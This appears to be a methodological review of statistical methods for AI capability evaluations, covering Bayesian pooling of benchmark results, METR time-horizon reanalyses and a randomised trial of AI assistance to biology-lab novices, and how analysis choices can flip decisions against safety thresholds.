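Some of the priors are again narrow. The spread between GAIA's difficulty levels has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which implies that an AI model should do almost as well on hard tasks as on easy ones. The spread between tasks has a scale of 0.5. Thousands of observations can overcome these priors, but 20 trials might not.

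In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 AI models, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that a beta-binomial extension markedly improved a hierarchical model's fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark.

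*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates how often AI models make mistakes when they judge the same answer repeatedly, and checks those estimates against human labels. On one benchmark, a binomial model gave intervals about twelve times narrower than a beta-binomial model's and underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial model did better, but on a harder benchmark its intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers in only 57% of settings.

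A normal distribution on the logit scale can also represent all-or-nothing tasks, because a large enough spread puts many tasks' success rates near 0 and 1. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a later tool from the UK AI Security Institute that uses this distribution because it was computationally more reliable than a beta-binomial model. The tool's prior on the spread between tasks is exponential with a mean of 1, which gives a 74% probability to spreads above 0.3, whereas the HiBayES prior on the spread between domains gives such values a probability of 0.3%. Even with the wider prior, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time in Pilditch's simulations with moderate differences between tasks.

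### Fixed questions and similar questions

If an AI model always solves some questions and never solves others, its score depends heavily on which questions are in the benchmark. Keller and colleagues studied this by estimating benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy separately for 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

On GPQA-Diamond, benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy had similar estimates but different uncertainty. The usual standard error was valid for generalised accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST points out that two AI models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on similar ones.

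Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of treating all 495 runs of an AI model (99 problems with five runs each) as independent, without distinguishing between performance on new problems and performance on the fixed set. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

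The mixed models that Keller and colleagues used have the same hierarchical structure as HiBayES, but they are not Bayesian as NIST describes them. NIST reports random effects and 95% confidence intervals, and mentions no priors or posteriors. The models are evidence that partial pooling is useful on real benchmarks, but they do not test priors or exceedance probabilities. Fitting a hierarchical model without a prior on the spread between groups is risky when there are few groups, because the best-fitting spread can be exactly zero, which means complete pooling.

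The mixed models divide the variance in results into differences between questions and inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same question. Two sets of questions in BIG-Bench Hard show why this is useful. The AI models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. However, results on the penguin questions varied more from question to question, and were more consistent across repeated attempts, than results on the logic questions.

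An evaluator can use this split to decide whether to repeat questions or find new ones. With *N* questions and *R* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(between-question variance + within-question variance / *R*) / *N*.

At a success rate of 83%, the variance between questions and the variance between attempts at the same question add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.141. With 20 questions and one attempt at each, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points. Ten attempts at each question reduce the standard error only to 7.6 points if differences between questions make up 80% of the variance, but to 4.4 points if they make up 20%.

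For the programming problems, Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median AI model. They still recommend two or three runs per problem, because a single run cannot separate the two kinds of variance. Their results come from one benchmark at a low sampling temperature, which makes an AI model's answers less variable, so repetition may be more useful on other benchmarks or at higher temperatures. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same division between noise from generating answers and noise from sampling questions, and applies it to all pairs of AI models in a large collection of results.

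### Clusters of similar prompts

A model's results may not be independent even across different questions. A set of attack prompts, for instance, often contains many slightly different prompts that exploit the same known weakness, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others. Llewellyn and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute developed a Bayesian model that finds such clusters automatically.

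The method first uses a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. It then groups nearby prompts into clusters. It estimates the number of clusters partly from the results, using a prior with a mean of about half the number of prompts. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, and the overall score is the average across clusters.

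The tests used four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts each on two small and fairly old AI models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. As mentioned earlier, the sample size was overstated by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, so in the worst case 56 prompts would provide only 10 independent samples. Clustering reduced the average error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. The clusters largely matched groups that people had made by hand.

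These predictions are for prompts that the analysis had not used, so they are better evidence than a good fit to known results. However, Llewellyn and colleagues drew the held-out prompts from the same hand-labelled groups as the rest. The gains therefore apply to new variations on familiar attacks and may not extend to a new kind of attack.

Averaging across clusters also changes the quantity being estimated, because a cluster with one prompt counts as much as a cluster with 20. On prompts that try to make Mamba produce terminal control codes, the estimated attack success rate fell from 31% to 26%. Part of that drop could come from the different weighting rather than from correcting statistical error.

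The interval also narrowed, from 22–40% with the conventional method to 24–28%, even though clustering had reduced the number of independent samples. It is narrower because it covers only the clusters already in the benchmark, each of which the researchers had tested many times. To cover similar tasks as well, an evaluator would need to add a distribution from which new clusters are drawn.

### Repeated attempts at a short list of tasks

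Repeated attempts also matter because an attacker may be able to try many times. Suppose one AI model always solves the same 20% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both average 20% on a single attempt, but with ten attempts per task, the first still solves 20% and the second solves about 89%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts Pass@*k*.

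Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that Pass@*k* is an unstable way to rank AI models when trials are few. They ran models 80 times on each problem from four mathematics competitions and compared rankings from fewer runs with the ranking from all 80. Rankings based on their Bayesian estimate approached the 80-run ranking with fewer runs than rankings based on Pass@*k*. With a uniform prior, this estimate always ranks models in the same order as their average scores, so the improvement came from using average success instead of Pass@*k*, while the Bayesian calculation added a measure of uncertainty.

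That method suits rankings better than thresholds, because it gives every problem its own uniform prior and does no pooling. Thirty such priors together imply a 95% probability that the average success rate is between about 40% and 60%. An AI model that failed all five attempts at each of 30 problems would get an estimate of 1/7, or 14%, and a probability of about 0.98 of exceeding a 10% threshold. The ranking is unaffected, because every AI model's estimate is pulled toward 50% in the same way. In Llewellyn and colleagues' comparisons, one set of attacks on Mamba had a raw success rate of 4%, but separate uniform priors for the 64 prompts raised the estimate to 7%, with an interval from 6% to 9%.

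A hierarchical model can avoid this by learning from all the tasks together that most success rates are near zero. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested a related method on 104 combinations of AI model and benchmark, each with 80 recorded trials per task. They modeled the common distribution of success rates as a mixture of beta distributions and estimated it from only five trials per task. They then used it to predict results over 60 attempts and compared the predictions with estimates from all 80 trials.

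On mathematics benchmarks with 30 to 53 problems, the hierarchical model's average prediction error was 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 for predictions from each problem's raw success rate. On 3,600 science questions, the errors were 1.4 and 13.7 points. The model's advantage depended on extrapolation, and a direct estimate was more accurate when there were already as many trials as the prediction required.

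The method also gives confidence intervals. For 20 AI models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, every model's 95% interval from five trials per problem contained its value from all 80 trials per problem, but the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. All the trials used the same 30 problems, so the comparison does not test predictions for new ones. Tironi and colleagues fitted the distribution by maximum likelihood, without a prior on its parameters, so the study also does not test how well an evaluator can choose a prior.

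Pilditch made a similar comparison to find out when an evaluator can stop early. The tool stops once the credible interval is narrow enough. In nine settings of about 2,000 trials each, stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average. The rule is stricter when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because stopping early could then miss a rare success. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so Pilditch checked this safeguard separately.

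### Decisions that nobody has tested

None of these studies set a capability threshold, a prior and a decision cutoff in advance, made a decision from a few trials, and then compared that decision with a later outcome. The comparisons by Tironi and colleagues and Pilditch come closest because they check estimates from few trials against estimates from many. But whether an error changes a decision depends on how close the success rate is to the threshold as well as on the size of the error, so a one-point error can matter more than a five-point one.

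Researchers also made some of the modelling choices after seeing the results. Luettgau and colleagues justify their use of a beta-binomial model by pointing to the pattern of success rates in the GAIA data, and in their software's documentation they describe it as a tool for use after the analyst has explored the data. This is normal in research meant to understand a data set. In a safety decision, it would let the evaluator choose a convenient analysis, which a plan fixed in advance is supposed to prevent.

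Researchers could run the missing test on archived results. They would write the plan using data from older AI models, apply it to ten trials per task family from a newer model, and check the decision against several hundred further trials. Repeating this for many AI models would show how often the plan missed a success rate above τ and how often it raised a false alarm. It would not show whether τ was the right threshold, because benchmark results do not record whether an AI model that exceeded it went on to cause harm.

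## Reanalyses of METR's time-horizon data

METR publishes the trial results behind the time horizon, its best-known measure of AI progress, and several analysts have fitted their own statistical models to these results. The analysts started from nearly the same trials, so their answers differ mostly because of how they analyzed the data.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time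 Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to each AI model's results:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation is close to the item response equation given earlier, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours with a slope of 1 and about 71 minutes with a slope of 0.6.

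METR calculates confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It repeatedly resamples task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The results show how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. Only the resampling is hierarchical. METR fits a curve to each AI model separately, without a common distribution or a posterior, so the method gives no exceedance probability.

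The January 2026 version of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, up from 170 (METR, 2026). It contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, which makes the strongest AI models hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

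METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### A Bayesian reanalysis with four growth curves

METR's curve gives the same chance of success to all tasks that take humans the same amount of time. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) drops that assumption in a Bayesian item response analysis of AI models up to GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025). Each task has its own difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean rises with the logarithm of human time. Each AI model's ability varies around a trend in release date, and the analysis estimates the task difficulties, abilities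 and trend together.

Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI models. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

Moss let AI coding assistants choose the priors, which appeared reasonable, and did not test how other priors would change the results. Moss expected the effect to be small because there was so much data. That is plausible for the abilities of AI models that have already attempted many tasks, but the choice of growth curve also acts like a prior and greatly affects the results.

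Moss tried four curves for ability over time. A linear trend means that the horizon doubles at a constant rate, which Moss estimated at once every 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). A quadratic trend makes the doublings come faster and faster, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well on a measure of how well a statistical model predicts results left out of the fit. They gave very different forecasts for when the 50% horizon would reach one month or 125 years of human work:

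| Growth curve | One month: mean date | 95% credible interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either length. Suppose a developer had to act if there was at least a 10% probability of a one-month horizon before 2028. The probability is below 2.5% with the linear curve and above 50% with the quadratic one. An evaluator could give each curve a prior probability and average the forecasts, but past results would barely change those probabilities, so the result would depend mostly on the prior. Any capability threshold that depends on a forecast has this problem, including Anthropic's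 acceleration threshold.

### Typical and marginal success

Moss claimed that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. The claim depends on the difference between two meanings of "80% success". The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a randomly chosen task of that length.

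Suppose that at every task length, a third of tasks are easy, a third are average and a third are hard. The AI model's logit of success is three units higher on easy tasks than on average tasks of the same length, and three units lower on hard ones. The model has a 50% chance of success on a four-hour task of average difficulty, and the slope is 1.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Average tasks | Hard tasks | Randomly picked task |
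|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 99% | 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 14 minutes | over 99% | 94% | 46% | 80% |

The typical 80% horizon is one hour, but the marginal one, which averages over easier and harder tasks of the same length, is 14 minutes. Harder tasks lower the average success rate more than easier tasks raise it, because success on the easier tasks is already close to 100%. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel out, so the two horizons are equal.

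Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ widely in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, and argued that the marginal figure is the one that matters in practice. This is right if the goal is to predict how an AI model will do on whatever task comes up next.

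### Why two Bayesian versions disagreed

In comments on the post, Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every trial at a given length, including trials on unusually hard tasks, so variation in difficulty makes the curve flatter. In the example above, an evaluator who ignored difficulty would see 65% success at one hour and 80% at 14 minutes, and a curve fitted to those results would put the 80% horizon near 14 minutes, not one hour. Moss conceded that it had been wrong to say METR measured typical success, but doubted that METR's figure was marginal either.

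METR's later *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) allows a more direct check using local regression, which follows the observed success rate on tasks of similar length without assuming a logistic curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 7 minutes with local regression and about 1 hour 10 minutes with the logistic curve. Both values are calculated back from the paper's noise-adjusted figures. If the logistic curve had overstated the marginal horizon tenfold on these tasks, the two methods should have differed much more. This is only one AI model, and a newer one than Moss had analysed, but it is good evidence against the claim as a general description of METR's method.

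Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a separate Bayesian version. He agreed that marginal success was the right target, but his 80% horizons for the best AI models of the time were about twice as long as METR's. His 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, and most of the differences were within the uncertainty. Kwa compared the figures for what he thought was Claude Opus 4.5. METR's horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and his marginal horizon was 5 minutes. Barry's and Moss's Bayesian estimates based on marginal success therefore differed by a factor of more than ten.

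Barry attributed the difference to how the two analyses handled human times, which were measured for some tasks and only estimated for others. Moss used one spread for all tasks, so errors in the estimates look like real variation in difficulty and shorten the marginal horizon. Barry treated measured and estimated tasks separately and defined the horizon only for tasks with measured times. Moss had already warned that treating human times as known made the credible intervals too narrow, and expected the gap between typical and marginal success to shrink if the times were modelled properly.

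Noise in the human times probably explains only part of the spread. METR's later estimate of these errors would account for a little under half of the variance Moss found in tasks with estimated times, and about an eighth in tasks that two people had completed. These fractions are rough because the errors also affect the fitted slope. Barry did not give the full details of his version in the thread, so readers could not check how much his priors or his selection of tasks contributed.

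### What changes when the assumptions change

Barry also wrote METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, which estimates how much each one affects the results for recent AI models:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Different success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Often lower |
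| Correction for noise in human times | Down about 30% (plausibly 0–60%) | Up about 20% (plausibly 0–50%) |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Less affected |
| Removal of an accidental penalty on the slope | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |

In its note, METR treats the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any of these. The bootstrap already includes this uncertainty, which often makes the interval extend by a factor of two in each direction. A few tasks can strongly affect one AI model's estimate. When the public tasks were removed, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

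The penalty in the last row was a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March. METR's method was not Bayesian, but its software pulled each slope towards zero, which has the same effect on the estimate as a normal prior centred on zero. Such a prior is poorly justified, because a slope of zero would implausibly mean that longer tasks are no harder than short ones.

Fitting a logistic curve can also produce a lower 50% horizon from better results. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve much flatter. METR showed the effect in a note by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A developer with a capability threshold at a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have acted on the original results but not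 on the improved ones.

Giving all AI models the same slope removes much of this sensitivity. In its note, METR compared the alternatives by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results, and the shared slope did best. Separate slope estimates were apparently so noisy that complete pooling worked better. METR left a fully Bayesian version for later, and its published series kept the logistic curve through the last addition in May.

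Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. In their hierarchical model, each task's difficulty depends on its human time, its family and a task-specific deviation whose size can change with task length. The model also allows for dependence between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Nguyen and Fithian fitted this model by maximum likelihood, without priors on the parameters, and averaged over difficulty to get the marginal probability of success.

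They found that task difficulty hardly rises as the time humans need increases from 2 to 30 minutes. An AI model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a threshold is set in this flat region, a model could cross it after only a small gain in ability. The straight-line relationship that Liu and colleagues reported summarizes the whole range well, but it can hide a flat stretch like this.

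Nguyen and Fithian tested their predictions on task families left out of the fit, and their estimates beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the curves were nearly the same for the strongest AI models.

Human completion times remain a weak point in all these analyses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's correction for random noise lowered recent horizons by about 30%, so the two adjustments would roughly cancel out if they simply multiplied. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by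 a factor of 2.3.

The growth rate is much more stable than the level. ErnestScribbler's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though it could change more if METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not show. Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months was also close to METR's estimate. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. A stable growth rate doesn't help much with a capability threshold, which usually depends on the level.

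### One threshold, several answers

Suppose a developer had promised to act when an AI model's 50% horizon passed 10 hours, and had tested Opus 4.6. METR's standard analysis gives 12 hours, so the developer would act. The developer would not act under any of three alternative analyses: a shared slope gives about 8 hours 20 minutes, using only private tasks gives 7 hours 11 minutes, and correcting for noise gives 7 hours 38 minutes. All four estimates lie inside the 95% interval that Cotra gives, and a competent analyst could defend any of them.

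The shared slope shortens Opus 4.6's 50% horizon but lengthens its 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to about 1 hour 35 minutes. An evaluator who wanted a high figure would therefore prefer METR's separate slopes at 50% and the shared slope at 80%.

A plan to estimate a "time horizon" needs to specify the tasks, the source of the human times, the success curve, the reliability level, and whether the figure refers to typical or marginal success, because the term alone leaves these choices open. The shared slope would have been a reasonable choice for a plan written after March 2026, since by then it had best predicted results on unseen task families.

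Alternatively, evaluators could commit to several analyses and report all of them, but they would still need a rule for when the results disagree. In the example, a developer that acts if any estimate is above 10 hours would act, and one that follows the majority would not. The first rule is more cautious, but each added analysis makes false alarms more likely, so the list of analyses also has to be fixed in advance.

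The reanalyses show how much reasonable answers can differ, but not which analysis METR or a developer would have chosen without knowing the results, because Moss, Barry, and Nguyen and Fithian all worked on data whose main pattern was already public. Holding out task families protects against some overfitting, but the held-out tasks came from the same suite and could not show whether the curve stays the same beyond 30 hours. There is also no true horizon available to compare the estimates with. As with the benchmark studies, good predictions do not show whether a threshold is in the right place.

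Forecasts recorded in advance can be tested against later results. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Evaluators could similarly test Moss's four curves against results from AI models released after December 2025. They would need longer tasks with measured human times, because the curves differ most at lengths that the older suite could not measure.

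## A randomised biology trial and its added Bayesian analysis

In a randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory, researchers fixed one analysis before seeing the results and added a hierarchical Bayesian one afterwards. This allows a closer comparison than the reanalyses of METR's data.

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the study from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet plus AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (77). Participants had eight weeks to work on five tasks without human guidance. The investigators and statisticians did not know who was in which group until they had finalised the planned analysis.

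### The planned analysis

The primary endpoint, which the researchers registered before participants started, was completing all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

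The planned test was a one-sided Fisher's exact test. It gave a P value of 0.759, which is the probability that at least four of the nine successful people would be in the AI group if AI access made no difference. For the result to be significant at the 5% level, at least eight of the nine would have had to be in the AI group.

Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports median forecasts of 12% and 27% for the same two rates. At the internet group's actual rate, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a developer that acted only on a significant result would have missed such an effect nearly two thirds of the time.

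The study was more informative about the absolute difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 9.9-point advantage for the internet group to a 6.9-point advantage for the AI group. This excludes the 21.6-point increase the researchers had planned for, but AI access could still have doubled a small success rate.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of these differences was significant either:

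| Task | AI group | Internet group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the cell culture rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The researchers had planned this as a supporting analysis but did not adjust for the number of tests.

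### The hierarchical model added afterwards

Because so few people had succeeded, the researchers then fitted a hierarchical logistic regression to all five tasks together, using 765 results (one per participant per task). In outline, the equation is

logit(*p*ᵢⱼ) = *α*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *δ*ⱼ × AIᵢ.

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that participant *i* succeeds at task *j*, *α*ⱼ is how easy the task is without AI, and *u*ᵢ is the participant's general skill. AIᵢ is 1 if participant *i* is in the AI group and 0 otherwise, so *δ*ⱼ is the effect of AI access on task *j*. The statistical model partially pools the five effects.

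The estimated risk ratio for completing the core sequence was 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 77.8% probability that it exceeds 1. The researchers also predicted the effect for new participants on a new task of the same kind. That predicted risk ratio, which they report in the abstract, was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of exceeding 1. Its upper limit happens to match that of the planned risk ratio, but the two intervals are for different quantities.

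The researchers call their priors "weakly informative" without giving the values in the paper, although they released their code. With only five tasks, the prior on how much the AI effect varies between tasks could matter a good deal. A rough calculation from the success counts shows this, using a flat prior on the average effect and ignoring that the same people attempted every task. The probability that AI access helps on a new task is 0.94 if the effects have a spread of 0.1 on the logit scale, but 0.71 if the spread is 0.5. The data favour the smaller spread by a factor of less than three, so an evaluator's choice of prior could easily determine which spread the analysis favours.

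As a sensitivity check, the researchers compared four models, with and without pooling across tasks and with and without a term for each participant's skill. They chose among the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, a measure of predictive accuracy. Including participants' skill improved the score by about 54 points. Pooling improved it by only about 2, which is too little to show that pooling predicts better. The overall estimates were broadly similar across the four models, but the estimates for individual tasks differed. The researchers report no check with different priors.

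None of the four versions directly addresses the dependence between the two tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so an advantage on the first task carries over to the second. Among people who had succeeded at cell culture, 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet group went on to produce the virus, a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.54. That comparison is no longer randomised, but it suggests that about half of the apparent advantage in virus production came from cell culture. Apart from its allowance for general skill, the statistical model treats the two results as separate evidence about the effect of AI.

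### Why the two analyses sound different

The planned analysis found no significant difference and slightly favoured the internet group, while the added Bayesian analysis estimated a 1.4-fold benefit for the AI group. The results differ partly because successes on the primary endpoint were rare. Active Site explains in its summary that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

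Averaging over tasks uses many more successes, but they are unevenly spread across the five tasks. On three of them, fewer than 20% of either group succeeded, so the other two, cell culture and micropipetting, supply a little over half of the information about the AI effect. Micropipetting was a warm-up exercise outside the core sequence.

Multiplying the success rates on separate tasks also does not give the rate of completing all of them. For the three core tasks, the product is 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the internet group, a ratio of 1.6 in favour of AI access. The actual completion rates were higher, at 5.2% and 6.6%, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. The hierarchical model accounts for this through each participant's skill, but it still uses results from all five tasks to estimate completion, so it can estimate a benefit from AI access even though the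 AI group completed the core tasks slightly less often.

A P value is calculated by assuming there is no effect, so a P value of 0.759 does not mean that there is a 76% probability of no effect. Only the posterior gives probabilities for effects of different sizes.

The result became more favourable to AI because the analysis pooled the other tasks, not because of the Bayesian calculation itself. With uniform priors and only the primary endpoint, the probability of any uplift (any improvement from AI access) is 0.36. Pooling the other tasks raises it to 0.78.

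### Applying possible thresholds

For the hierarchical model, the paper gives only the probability that each risk ratio exceeds 1. A normal distribution for the logarithm of each ratio, fitted to the published interval, can approximate the probabilities of larger effects. For a ratio above 1, it gives 0.78 and 0.85, close to the published figures.

| Threshold for the risk ratio | Core sequence, no pooling | Core sequence, pooled | New task, pooled |
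|---|---|---|---|
| Any uplift (above 1) | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.15 | about 0.30 | about 0.41 |
| 2-fold | 0.07 | about 0.07 | about 0.13 |

"Any uplift" would be a poor threshold for a cautious developer. A prior centred on no effect already puts the probability of some uplift at 0.5, so a developer who acts when that probability exceeds 0.1 would have to act before running the study.

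With a 1.5-fold threshold, that developer would act on all three quantities, while one with a cutoff of 0.5 would act on none. With a 2-fold threshold and a cutoff of 0.1, the decision depends on which quantity the developer uses, because only the new-task estimate, at about 0.13, is above the cutoff. That estimate is close enough to the cutoff that the developer should calculate it from the actual posterior draws.

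Pooling barely changes the probability of a doubling in the core sequence, although it more than doubles the probability of any uplift. It raises the central estimate but rules out some of the very large ratios that a few successes cannot exclude.

### If the Bayesian analysis had been the plan

If the researchers had fixed the same hierarchical model and priors in advance, the posterior would have been identical, but the headline result would have been a 78% probability of some uplift on the core sequence, with a wide interval, instead of "no significant difference". Readers could also have given that probability more weight, because the researchers could not have chosen the method in response to the difference between the groups.

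It is not clear that the researchers would have chosen to pool the tasks. At the completion rates they expected, the simple test had 90% power, so they had little reason to use anything more complicated. The need for pooling became apparent only when few people succeeded.

The researchers could still have added the hierarchical model before unblinding, in response to the low success rates and without knowing whether pooling would favour the AI group. They registered their full statistical analysis plan after the study had started but before unblinding. By then they knew that successes were rare, so they replaced the z-test in their original registration with Fisher's test. They also lowered the success criterion for virus production after the study ended, again before unblinding.

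For a safety decision, the plan would also have needed a threshold, a cutoff, and a choice between the core sequence and a new task. The researchers were not making a release decision, so they had no reason to specify these.

### Why the post hoc label matters

The same results give a risk ratio of 0.79 for observed completion, 1.15 for the average success rate over all five tasks, 1.32 for the pooled core sequence, and 1.42 for a new task. Each has a reasonable justification, so someone who wanted to report either harm or benefit from AI access could have chosen a figure to support it.

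The posterior does not correct for this freedom. In a simple analysis of one effect with a flat prior, the probability of a benefit reaches 0.85 in about 15% of studies even if there is no effect. If the analyst can report the better of two independent analyses, the share rises to about 28%. Analyses of the same participants are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

The choice of which tasks to pool seems to have made little difference here. In the rough calculation from the success counts, the average odds ratio is 1.40 whether it includes all five tasks or only the core three. The researchers also labelled the Bayesian analysis as post hoc and showed the results of all four statistical models, which leaves less room for selective reporting.

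Summaries can easily leave out such labels. Active Site's own summary states the primary result and then gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift. That range matches the Bayesian interval for the core sequence, but the summary does not say that the researchers added the Bayesian analysis later. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that a pre-registration should contain only information that helps readers distinguish confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones.

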